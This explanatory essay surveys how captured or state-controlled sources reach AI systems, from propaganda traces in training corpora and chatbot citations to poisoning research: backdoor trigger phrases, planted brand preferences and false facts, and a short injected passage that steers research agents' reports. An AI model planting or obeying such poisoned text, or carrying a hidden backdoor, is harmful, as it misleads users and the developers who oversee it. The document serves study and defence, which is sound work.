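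Their concern has some basis, because anonymity protected the editors behind Portland Communications' paid changes just as it protects honest ones. If editors' names were known, investigators could trace who was paying, but anyone with a grudge could also threaten a volunteer at home, as Haim threatened Fabian. Wikipedia's arbitration committee can ban an account for breaking the rules without knowing who owns it, although a banned editor may come back under another username.

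### Why successful threats are hard to count

Reporters who resist a threat can speak about it more easily than those who give in. Fabian published his story, and *I wrote about George Santos. Then he made a violent threat* (Allyn, 2026) is by an NPR reporter who had covered federal investigations into the former congressman's bets. To speak out, a reporter who gave in would have to admit to publishing something false, and may also fear that the threats will resume. Fabian told Calcalist that he may only have been the first to go public, and that others "may have changed articles".

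Suppose gamblers threaten 100 reporters and half give in. If half of those who refuse go public, but only one of the 50 who give in does, the public will hear of 25 refusals and one surrender. Threats would then seem to work about 4% of the time instead of 50%. These numbers are invented, but the public record would understate how often threats work whenever reporters who refuse are much more willing to speak than those who give in.

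People also hide payments, but moving the money left records in Peru, Argentina and the Clock Tower X case, whereas a threat that works may leave no record. Court records show the lawsuits that companies file but not the letters that persuade a small website to delete a page. Sometimes seeing what happened to a colleague deters a reporter without any letter.

Threats might come to light more often than bribes because someone who took a bribe has done something wrong, while someone who gave in to a death threat is a victim and may talk once the danger has passed. But a reporter who had gone along with Aviv's first email would have had nothing to disclose, since it looked like an ordinary request for a correction and contained neither an offer nor a threat.

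Anonymous surveys can reach some of the people who stay silent. *Journalists under Pressure*, a 2017 Council of Europe study by Marilyn Clark and Anna Grech, surveyed 940 journalists in Europe and neighbouring countries about intimidation and other interference with their work. In response to such pressure, 31% said they had toned down stories and 15% said they had dropped some. The sample was not random, and journalists who had been threatened may have been more willing to answer, which would make the figures too high, though shame about giving in could make them too low. The percentages also count journalists, not articles, so they don't measure how much true material went unpublished.

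Wikipedia offers slightly better evidence, because it keeps old versions of most articles. If an editor mentions receiving a legal threat, a researcher can see that the editor deleted a sentence the next day. But the old versions don't show what editors were too frightened to add.

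## Traces of controlled media in training data and chatbot answers

Researchers can study the many articles a government dictates to newspapers, whereas an editor frightened into silence leaves no text to find. Waight and colleagues used such dictated articles to trace the Chinese government's wording into training data and commercial chatbots. They ran six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They accept that each result could have a more innocent explanation, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

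### Scripted articles in a training corpus

The researchers began with text whose origin they knew. China's central government sometimes sends newspapers a script to print, and earlier research had traced 530,694 articles to such scripts, including some in commercial newspapers rather than Communist Party ones. A newspaper that prints a script because the government told it to is a captured source, at least for that article. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping, and called the whole collection state-coordinated media.

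They then looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. A program compared five-word sequences in the 189 million documents there with those in the articles. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Even among the pairs that only just counted as a match, human readers judged that at least 86% involved copying, either from one another or from a third text.

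The matches were concentrated in documents about politics. Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned a political leader or institution matched, depending on which one, whereas documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. A model could therefore learn a good part of what it knows about Chinese politics from the state, even if most of its Chinese text came from ordinary pages.

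Waight and colleagues say the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. For that ratio, they counted copies of state text on any website but Wikipedia's text only on its own site. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as state text, the ratio fell to about 12 to one.

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, though that was higher than the 7.64% for all the Chinese documents. The websites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's, a machine manufacturer's and one for reading fiction. A developer who blocked every government and news site on the researchers' lists would have kept about 88% of the matched documents, though the lists probably missed some sites.

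Most matches were also partial. Many were pages that combined several unrelated items, one of which contained official wording. People in China may repeat such wording out of habit, caution or agreement, so a factory with a slogan on its website has not necessarily been paid or threatened. The 1.64% measures how far official language has spread, not how many sources the government controls.

### Phrases that commercial models could complete

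OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so finding text in an open corpus does not prove that either company trained on it. The researchers therefore tested whether the companies' models could recite it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something very close to the last ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for the other phrases.

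The state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones, so the models had probably seen them many times, though not necessarily in a newspaper. Chinese officials use set formulas such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds", and a model might finish one without having seen the original article. To check how predictable the phrases were, the researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a large sample of Chinese web pages. Only about 6% of the state openings always led to the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, several of which were copyright notices and disclaimers.

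### Extra training on scripted news

A model can recite a slogan without its other answers changing. To find out whether state text changes answers, the researchers needed a model whose training they could control. They used Llama 2, a freely downloadable model from Meta that had learned from very little Chinese text, and gave three copies of it extra training on different material:

- scripted news articles
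- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages, with state-coordinated text removed

The researchers trained each copy on up to 64,000 documents, then gave it the same short training, in English, in following instructions. They asked all three copies 144 questions in Chinese about China. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 without the extra documents and judged which was more favourable to China. If the documents made no difference, GPT-4o would pick the retrained copy's answer about half the time. It picked the answer from the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time.

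When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered that China is "an autocratic country". The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied this and called China "a democratic country". The copy trained on other state-controlled news also denied this, but described China's system as a hybrid.

All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, so part of the shift came from Chinese text in general. But scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, which suggests that the script itself mattered. The effect also spread to questions in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the articles' simplified Chinese, and weaker in English.

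This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text and watched the answers change. It probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. The researchers trained Llama 2 on the articles last, and text used late in training tends to influence a model more, whereas developers of commercial models mix such articles with a vast amount of other material. The effect also shrank when the researchers did the instruction training in Chinese instead of English, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

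### The same question in two languages

If commercial models had learned from state-coordinated text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, as Llama 2's were. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine human judges could compare them without knowing the original language. The judges rated the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

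The researchers then used AI models as judges to compare more answers. The answer written in Chinese was more favourable to China in this share of comparisons:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet: 68.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6% | GPT-4o: 84.0% |

The larger model in each pair had the larger gap, so greater ability did not remove it.

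The comparison can't rule out that people who write in Chinese sincerely think better of China than people who write in English do. But several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese. Patriotism would not obviously explain that, but the influence of Chinese state media might, because they often defend both governments. The comparison also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, because English-language writing about China may be too harsh.

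The gap could also come from suppression. China's censors remove criticism as well as supplying scripts, so the Chinese text left for training would contain less criticism even without the scripts. The Llama 2 experiment tested only the effect of adding text. In the commercial models, the effects of adding and removing text are mixed together.

Because questions that researchers invent may not resemble what people ask, the fifth study took 822 questions mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from real ChatGPT conversations in Chinese, and another 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap appeared again with these questions. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the collection opened with a request about Chinese politics. Almost half of these requests were for writing, such as a school essay or work document, and about 30% sought information or an opinion. Users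 who share such writing pass any slant in it on to readers who did not consult a chatbot themselves.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case because of its size and the strength of its censorship. For the last study, the researchers chose 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that each country's media would supply much of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's press freedom score.

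The less free a country's press was, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern largely held when the researchers compared each national language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It generally disappeared when they asked about the United States in the same languages, so the models were not simply more favourable about every country in those languages. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, possibly because the models avoided judging politicians.

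Only ten of the 37 countries fell into the two lowest categories of press freedom. Countries without a free press also differ from Sweden or Denmark in many other ways. Some of their languages, for example, have little text online, which could make a model's answers vaguer or blander. Because the press freedom score combines economic pressure, laws and attacks on journalists, the study can't separate the effect of state advertising, as in Hungary, from the effect of prison sentences.

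The researchers also asked models about a subject without propaganda, childhood vaccination schedules, which public health agencies publish in standard wording. The results suggested that institutions other than state media can also shape answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. A large company that publishes most of the text about its own products might have a similar influence on answers about them.

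### Results on newer models

The main results came from old models. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for the human judges in November 2023, and the other tests of commercial models ran between March 2024 and February 2025. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, explains that the paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and that companies had essentially retired its models by then. The team therefore repeated the tests on newer models and published the results on a website.

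The *Model Audit* page repeats the two-language comparison with nine models released after those in the paper, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. GPT-5.5's answers in a country's own language also still favoured its rulers more where the media were less free.

A small gap between a model's answers in different languages can mean that the model has little slant or that it has the same slant in each language. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were judged more favourable in Chinese than in English in only 59% of comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable, describing China's system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* also compares different models in the same language and places every combination of model and language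 on one scale. On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A developer could also close the gap by having a model translate every question into English first, which would hide the influence of Chinese text without removing the influence of what the model had learned in English.

Refusals make the newer results harder to interpret. The paper counted refusals as answers, and they usually lost the comparison, while the website leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. According to *Cross-National Audit*, this removed 33.6% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the 37-country test but only 2.5% for GPT-5.5. If models refuse the most sensitive questions, the remaining questions may understate or overstate the gap, and comparisons between models become less reliable.

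Newer models also completed more of the state phrases, but some of the apparent increase may come from changes in the test that *Memorization Evidence* describes. The researchers now accept a match anywhere in the model's output, while the paper checked only the beginning. They applied this rule to both old and new models, but they told only the new ones to continue the text without comment and let them write four times as much. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases in the same model avoids this problem, and in that comparison the models still completed the state phrases more often.

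### Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl

China's government wrote its scripts for Chinese readers, and Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government intended the effects they found. DFRLab thinks the operators of the Pravda network, by contrast, almost certainly mean to influence chatbots. The network's websites are made to look like news portals and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The sites publish far more than a human newsroom could.

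DFRLab found that the Common Crawl archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site had a directory of all its pages for crawlers, which made it easy to copy. But many ordinary publishers provide one to attract search engines, so the directory is weak evidence that the network intended to reach chatbots.

Even 40,000 pages are a tiny part of the archive, and would make up only about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, and cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Propaganda could make up a large share of a corpus's text on a narrow subject, as official text did for Chinese political meetings, but DFRLab did not measure the Pravda pages' share of the text on any subject.

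It could not test their effect on a model either. The largest suitable model it could find was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on text from before December 2023, when most Pravda pages did not yet exist. DFRLab used the model to test older material, giving it an opening sentence and checking whether it could continue the text:

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
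| Article from the Russian state broadcaster RT | at least 17 copies in 2023 | continued almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | nearly 10,000 pages | no text reproduced |
| News pages of Chinese public relations firms | empty shells | no text reproduced |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | readable text | continued almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda site | about 40,000 pages by November 2025 | mostly too recent to test |

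The RT article, from January 2023, promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the model could reproduce the article because Common Crawl had saved it so often. The number of copies may have mattered more than the size of the website, since the far larger Reliable Russian News left no detectable trace.

The lack of a trace is weak evidence, because models can recite only a small part of what they learned from. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for one fairly small model. If Llama could recite 1% of the pages it learned from, a test of 50 pages would find nothing about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Larger models recite more, so a test of them is less likely to find nothing. Meta's filters may also have removed the site.

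Reciting the RT article doesn't show that Llama would repeat the article's claims when answering questions either. A model could continue the article from its opening sentence and still tell a user that the story was false, because its training data also included the rebuttals. DFRLab doesn't describe asking Llama about the laboratories.

Press releases are the closest thing in the audit to a paid source. The websites of the Chinese public relations firms also carry readable announcements that companies and other organisations pay to circulate. The CGTN release advertised a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, and Llama could continue it almost word for word and reproduce phone numbers and web addresses from other announcements. A company might therefore get text into a model by paying for a press release, without corrupting any journalist, though only under its own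 name.

### Propaganda among chatbots' citations

Retrieval is easier to audit because chatbots often show which pages they used. In October and November 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line against Iran, China and other American adversaries, asked each of three chatbots about 180 questions. The questions covered the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) reports that 57% of the answers cited at least one "state-aligned" outlet.

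Much of that figure depends on Al Jazeera, the broadcaster funded mainly by Qatar. FDD's own experts chose which outlets to count. They included Al Jazeera because of its funding, its links to the ruling family and the lack of press freedom in Qatar, but left out the BBC because it controls its own editorial decisions. Many people would distinguish Al Jazeera's reporting on Ukraine from that of the Pravda network, which FDD also counted.

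A rough calculation shows how much the 57% figure could change if Al Jazeera isn't counted as propaganda. Three chatbots answering 180 questions each would give 540 answers, and about 308 of those (57%) would cite a state-aligned outlet. Siskind counted 228 citations of Al Jazeera, so at most 228 answers cited it. That leaves at least 80 answers, or about 15% of the total, that cited some other state-aligned outlet. For a reader who doesn't regard Al Jazeera as propaganda, the figure is therefore between about 15% and 57%.

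The result also depends on the questions, two-thirds of which were deliberately slanted and all of which ended with an instruction to cite sources. Chatbots cited China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, for 20% of the questions about Taiwan. That could be reasonable if the user wanted to know Beijing's position. Chatbots also cited the Pravda network or TASS, a Russian state news agency, for 20% of the neutrally worded questions about Ukraine, which is more worrying. In one case, Claude cited Pravda for the latest casualty figures.

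A chatbot can cite an outlet without repeating its view. Siskind found that answers were often more balanced than the pages they linked to, and worries that users who click through will read something more extreme. In her example, ChatGPT said that more than 50% of Gaza was under Israeli military control, but cited an Al Jazeera headline that gave a figure of 70%. However, the 70% referred to "no-go zones", which may not be the same as areas under military control. The chatbots also changed during the six weeks of testing. Claude began answering some questions from general knowledge without naming a source, so the study missed any sources behind those answers.

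NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites' reliability and so has a commercial interest in the problem, tested whether 11 chatbots would repeat ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. The chatbots repeated the claims far more often in Mandarin than in English. Because NewsGuard chose claims it already knew to be false and in circulation, the test shows how chatbots handle known propaganda, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

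Audits of this kind can also measure the wrong thing. Gazzetta, which studies how chatbots answer questions about Iran in Persian, discovered that for some models it had been testing another company's search index instead of the model's own retrieval. Gazzetta's repeat of the study, *The engine behind the answer*, found that the search system explained much of what had looked like differences between models, and that the vocabulary of the question had a large effect on every model.

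### Deliberate targeting or a lack of other sources

A chatbot may repeat propaganda because someone flooded the web to make that happen, or because it found little else on the subject. Researchers call a subject with few reliable sources a *data void*. Blocking the Pravda network would help if flooding were the cause, but in a data void the chatbot would have nothing to cite or would cite another unreliable page.

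DFRLab argues that chatbots were targeted deliberately, but part of its case also fits the other explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have had chatbots in mind. It says false stories about the Ukrainian laboratories are especially likely to affect models because so little non-Russian reporting exists on the subject. Few journalists outside Russia have a reason to write at length about a plot that did not happen. NewsGuard likewise attributes the Mandarin results to the material available to the chatbots, because Chinese state content heavily influences Mandarin-language websites.

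Data voids may not fully explain why propaganda appears in chatbot answers. Many reliable outlets cover casualties in Ukraine, but Claude still cited Pravda on the subject. Siskind put the same question to Google and found no Pravda page in the first 100 results. This was one question on one day, but it suggests that a person searching the web had better sources than the chatbot used.

The chatbot may not have been able to read those sources. Siskind cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. Many also charge readers. State media usually do neither, because their owners want the largest possible audience and do not depend on subscriptions. A subject that is well covered for human readers can therefore be close to a data void for a chatbot. Siskind also attributes Al Jazeera's prominence to its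 success in optimising pages for AI systems, but her evidence fits the simpler explanation that Al Jazeera has a very large free archive and lets search crawlers in.

Counting citations, as FDD did, cannot show whether chatbots repeat propaganda because the Pravda network flooded a subject or because the subject has little reliable coverage. A more direct test would compare flooded subjects with ones the network ignored, choosing subjects with equally little reliable coverage. If chatbots repeated propaganda equally often on both, that would suggest that the flooding had no effect. Researchers could also publish accurate pages on a few of the flooded subjects and see whether the answers improved.

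They can also work together. Propaganda has more effect on a subject that reliable outlets have ignored, so propagandists have reason to look for these data voids and fill them. Someone with money or power can also create a data void, as China's censors do by removing criticism. The air purifier company would do the same if it silenced the only reviewer who had measured the ozone.

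## Experiments on how little captured text changes an AI system's answers

DFRLab's warning about the Pravda network relies partly on an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the experiment in October 2025. The result is solid, but it concerns a phrase that nobody else writes about. Experiments on preferences and beliefs give a better idea of how much text a company or government would need to change an AI system's answers.

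### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training corpus. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call such a hidden response a *backdoor*.

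To check whether the backdoor worked, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's writing with and without the phrase. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish, and a rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. That was 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest model, but only 0.00016% for the largest:

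420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of roughly 1,700 tokens each. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share, so a larger corpus gives little protection against this kind of attack.

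Extra clean text probably made so little difference because none of it contained the trigger phrase. The model's only examples of what follows the phrase came from the 250 documents. Thousands of other documents discuss the war in Ukraine or a popular car, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could change what a model says about those topics. The result may be more relevant to an air purifier that hardly anyone has reviewed, because its name is also a rare phrase.

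Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They cite *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which a similar backdoor survived that training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another of their own tests, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

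The share of training text that is corrupted still matters for some outcomes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of a model's training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew with the corrupted share, and they used larger shares than researchers who plant backdoors. Making a model worse at everything would therefore take much more text than planting one odd response. Changing an answer on a disputed subject would probably take an amount in between.

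### Planted preferences between brands

A manufacturer would normally want a chatbot to favour its product in answers to ordinary questions, without any trigger phrase. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* introduced a test for this kind of attack, using pairs of competitors such as Citroën and Renault. The attack succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to an answer that favours the brand promoted in the poisoned data than to one that favours its rival.

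Graf and colleagues reused three of these pairs. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted texts making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. These were the results for the largest model:

| Planted share of tokens | Favoured the planted brand before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
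| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest share of captured text shifted the model's brand preference by about 11 percentage points before instruction training, but only about 2 points remained afterward. With 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a 2-point difference could be due to chance. Larger models lost more of the planted preference. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after instruction training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, commercial models might keep almost none of it, but they are far larger than any model in this test and go through different later training.

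The results also give a rough check on whether the amount of planted text affects preferences more than its share of the training data, as it does for trigger phrases. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share means more planted text for a bigger model. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 planted tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text overall. The shifts were less similar at about twice that amount of planted text, with 16.0 points for one model and 11.2 for a much larger one. Before instruction training, a larger corpus seems to give only limited protection against planted preferences too.

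For the largest model, 0.001% of the corpus was about 520,000 tokens, or over 10,000 short comments of roughly 50 tokens each. Only about one in 25 comments posted on crawled pages would end up in the final corpus, so a spammer would have to post around 260,000.

The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and a difference in probability is weaker than a recommendation. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to a sentence praising Citroën than to the same sentence about Renault and still give a balanced answer when somebody asks which car to buy.

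### Planted false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a model would accept a false fact and use it. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot model, on AI-written documents that treated the fact as true. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

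The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F also used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Models often defended such claims when another model argued against them. Absurd claims needed more documents, and models gave them up more easily. A model trained on a false law of gravity applied it in physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to find the error in a text.

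Facts were easier to plant if the model already assigned them a fairly high probability. This would help the purifier company, because a purifier that gives off no ozone is believable, but it would not help someone trying to deny a famous event.

Changing the apparent credibility of the documents made little difference. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in them with famous or invented ones, or removed them altogether, and the model accepted the facts about equally often. If this also holds for ordinary training, a captured expert's reputation may add little to the effect of each page once it is in the corpus. The reputation could still help get the page into the corpus, and it would help with retrieval. The test did not include reputable and disreputable documents that contradicted each other, a case in which a model might learn to prefer one kind.

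These conditions strongly favoured the false facts. The planted documents made up half of the extra training text, and the model trained on them last, as Llama 2 did with the Chinese state news.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) shows how strongly the conditions matter. When researchers continued a model's training on false statements with no clean text mixed in, the model's preference visibly shifted after only about 100,000 tokens. Its answers tended to change abruptly rather than gradually, and some statements were much easier to change than others after the same amount of training. A developer who tested the model shortly before such a change might see almost no sign of it.

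| Experiment | What the researchers planted | Amount of text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger phrase | 420,000 tokens | Worked in models of up to 13 billion parameters |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Preference for a brand | About 520,000 tokens | Shift of 11.2 points, then 2.3 after instruction training |
| Slocum and colleagues | A false fact | 1 million to 5 million tokens | Model usually accepted plausible facts |
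| *Layer of Truth* | A false statement | About 100,000 tokens, with no clean text | Preference began to shift |

The amounts are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and planted the text at different stages. Still, Slocum and colleagues needed 8 to 40 times as many documents as the backdoor experiment, even though their conditions were easier. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it takes to change a belief.

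Medical misinformation is more worrying because a small change in a model's answers can hurt someone. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, tested the effect of false medical claims in training data. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, harmful answers to questions designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

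### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding honest text in some cases made planted text much more effective. They studied fine-tuning, the extra training that developers give a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had shown that a model can still pick up another model's habits from such data, apparently through faint patterns in the choice of numbers. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on the lists, and it never answered in German.

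They then added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users. After this, the retrained model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

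Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists helped the model learn which feature of the poisoned examples to connect with German. Every poisoned example was a list of numbers requested by Michael, so the model could connect German with either the lists or his name. Connecting it with lists took a smaller adjustment, but that connection had no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists showed that other people's lists did not go with German, which left Michael's name as the remaining explanation for the German.

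They express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the habit that the model shows when somebody mentions Michael:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × k))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and k the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they differ only in lacking the name and the habit. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to connecting the habit with the task and with the name. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

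L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

With 100,000 closely matching clean examples,

L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

This is close to what happened, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the match doesn't prove the explanation. If q is 0, clean examples change nothing. Likewise, general instruction data had no effect in the real experiment when it replaced the clean lists.

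The effect also occurs without hidden patterns in numbers. When the researchers trained the same model on 600 outdated bird names given to Michael, it rarely wrote like someone from the nineteenth century. After they added 20,000 current bird names given to other users, it did so in 71.9% of its answers to Michael. In another experiment, they trained on examples of a model gaming its tests, all with a special instruction. Adding ordinary answers without the instruction raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the instruction was present.

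For captured sources, the finding mainly matters to developers who check one source's text at a time. A batch that looks harmless, and is harmless alone, may have an effect once they combine it with similar honest text. A reviewer who is honest about every company but one might supply that honest text herself. Her critical reviews of other purifiers would show the model that reviews are not always favourable, and the sponsor's name would distinguish the slanted ones. Clarke and colleagues tested neither this nor training from scratch. Their language models were small, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the number-list experiment needed about 500 poisoned examples even with plenty of clean ones.

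### A few passages in retrieval

Changing a chatbot's answers through retrieval can take far less text, because the chatbot reads only a handful of pages before it answers. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers gave three models a single false passage with each question. If the passage was relevant, accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant text and the style of the false passage usually made little difference.

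A model in that test could not look for better evidence. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes an artificial internet in which AI agents could search without limit. The researchers placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results and left the truthful pages available. Accuracy collapsed in six leading models, which did little extra searching and remained too confident in their answers. In Besley and Prat's model, one honest newspaper informs every voter, but here the agents often answered wrongly even though truthful pages were available. Getting a false article to the top of a real search engine's results is much harder than placing it there in an experiment, unless a captured source already ranks first.

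A source can change an answer without publishing anything false. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 210 questions on 42 controversial subjects. The researchers added documents that argued for only one side, then repeated the test with documents for the other side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims supported by their sources.

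Another model scored each answer as 1 if it supported a proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The average is therefore the share of supportive answers minus the share of opposed ones:

| One-sided documents added per subject | Average share of the subject's documents | Average score with supporting documents | Average score with opposing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
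| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The gap between the last two columns shows how much the answers depended on which side supplied the extra documents. It was 0.24 with two documents per subject and 0.70 with seven. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote these answers, and answers from four other companies' models also shifted toward the added documents.

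The shares count only documents from a collection of arguments about each subject, so the same documents would make up a much smaller share of the web. The researchers also told the models to answer only from the five documents supplied, and a chatbot free to use its general knowledge might have changed its answers less. Their questions had no accepted answer, whereas a missing ozone figure concerns a fact.

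Beliefs that a model takes from its prompt, where retrieved passages also go, seem easier to correct than beliefs from training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept facts supplied with the question. When challenged, it gave them up more readily than models that had each learned one fact from 10,000 documents did. A user may therefore get a better answer by questioning a retrieved claim, but would first need some reason to doubt it.

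### Thirteen words on a page that research agents keep finding

Research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that these searches often lead to the same sources, which weakens the protection that running many searches should give against one misleading page. They asked 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a restaurant, and tested three openly available agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, from start to finish.

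User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages these agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. The agents also retrieved some of the same pages for differently worded questions. STORM retrieved each of 163 user-generated pages for at least two questions on the same topic, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

The researchers did not post anything online. They intercepted the search results and added a passage of about 13 words, promoting an invented product or service, to one page that the agent often retrieved on each topic. They then counted how many reports named the invention:

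| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-generated share of retrieved pages | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Runs in which the agent received the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports that named the invention, out of all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Reports that named it, out of runs that received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The success rates of 38% to 51% in the paper's abstract cover only the runs in which the agent received the altered text. Across all runs, one sentence about something that does not exist still succeeded 22% to 37% of the time.

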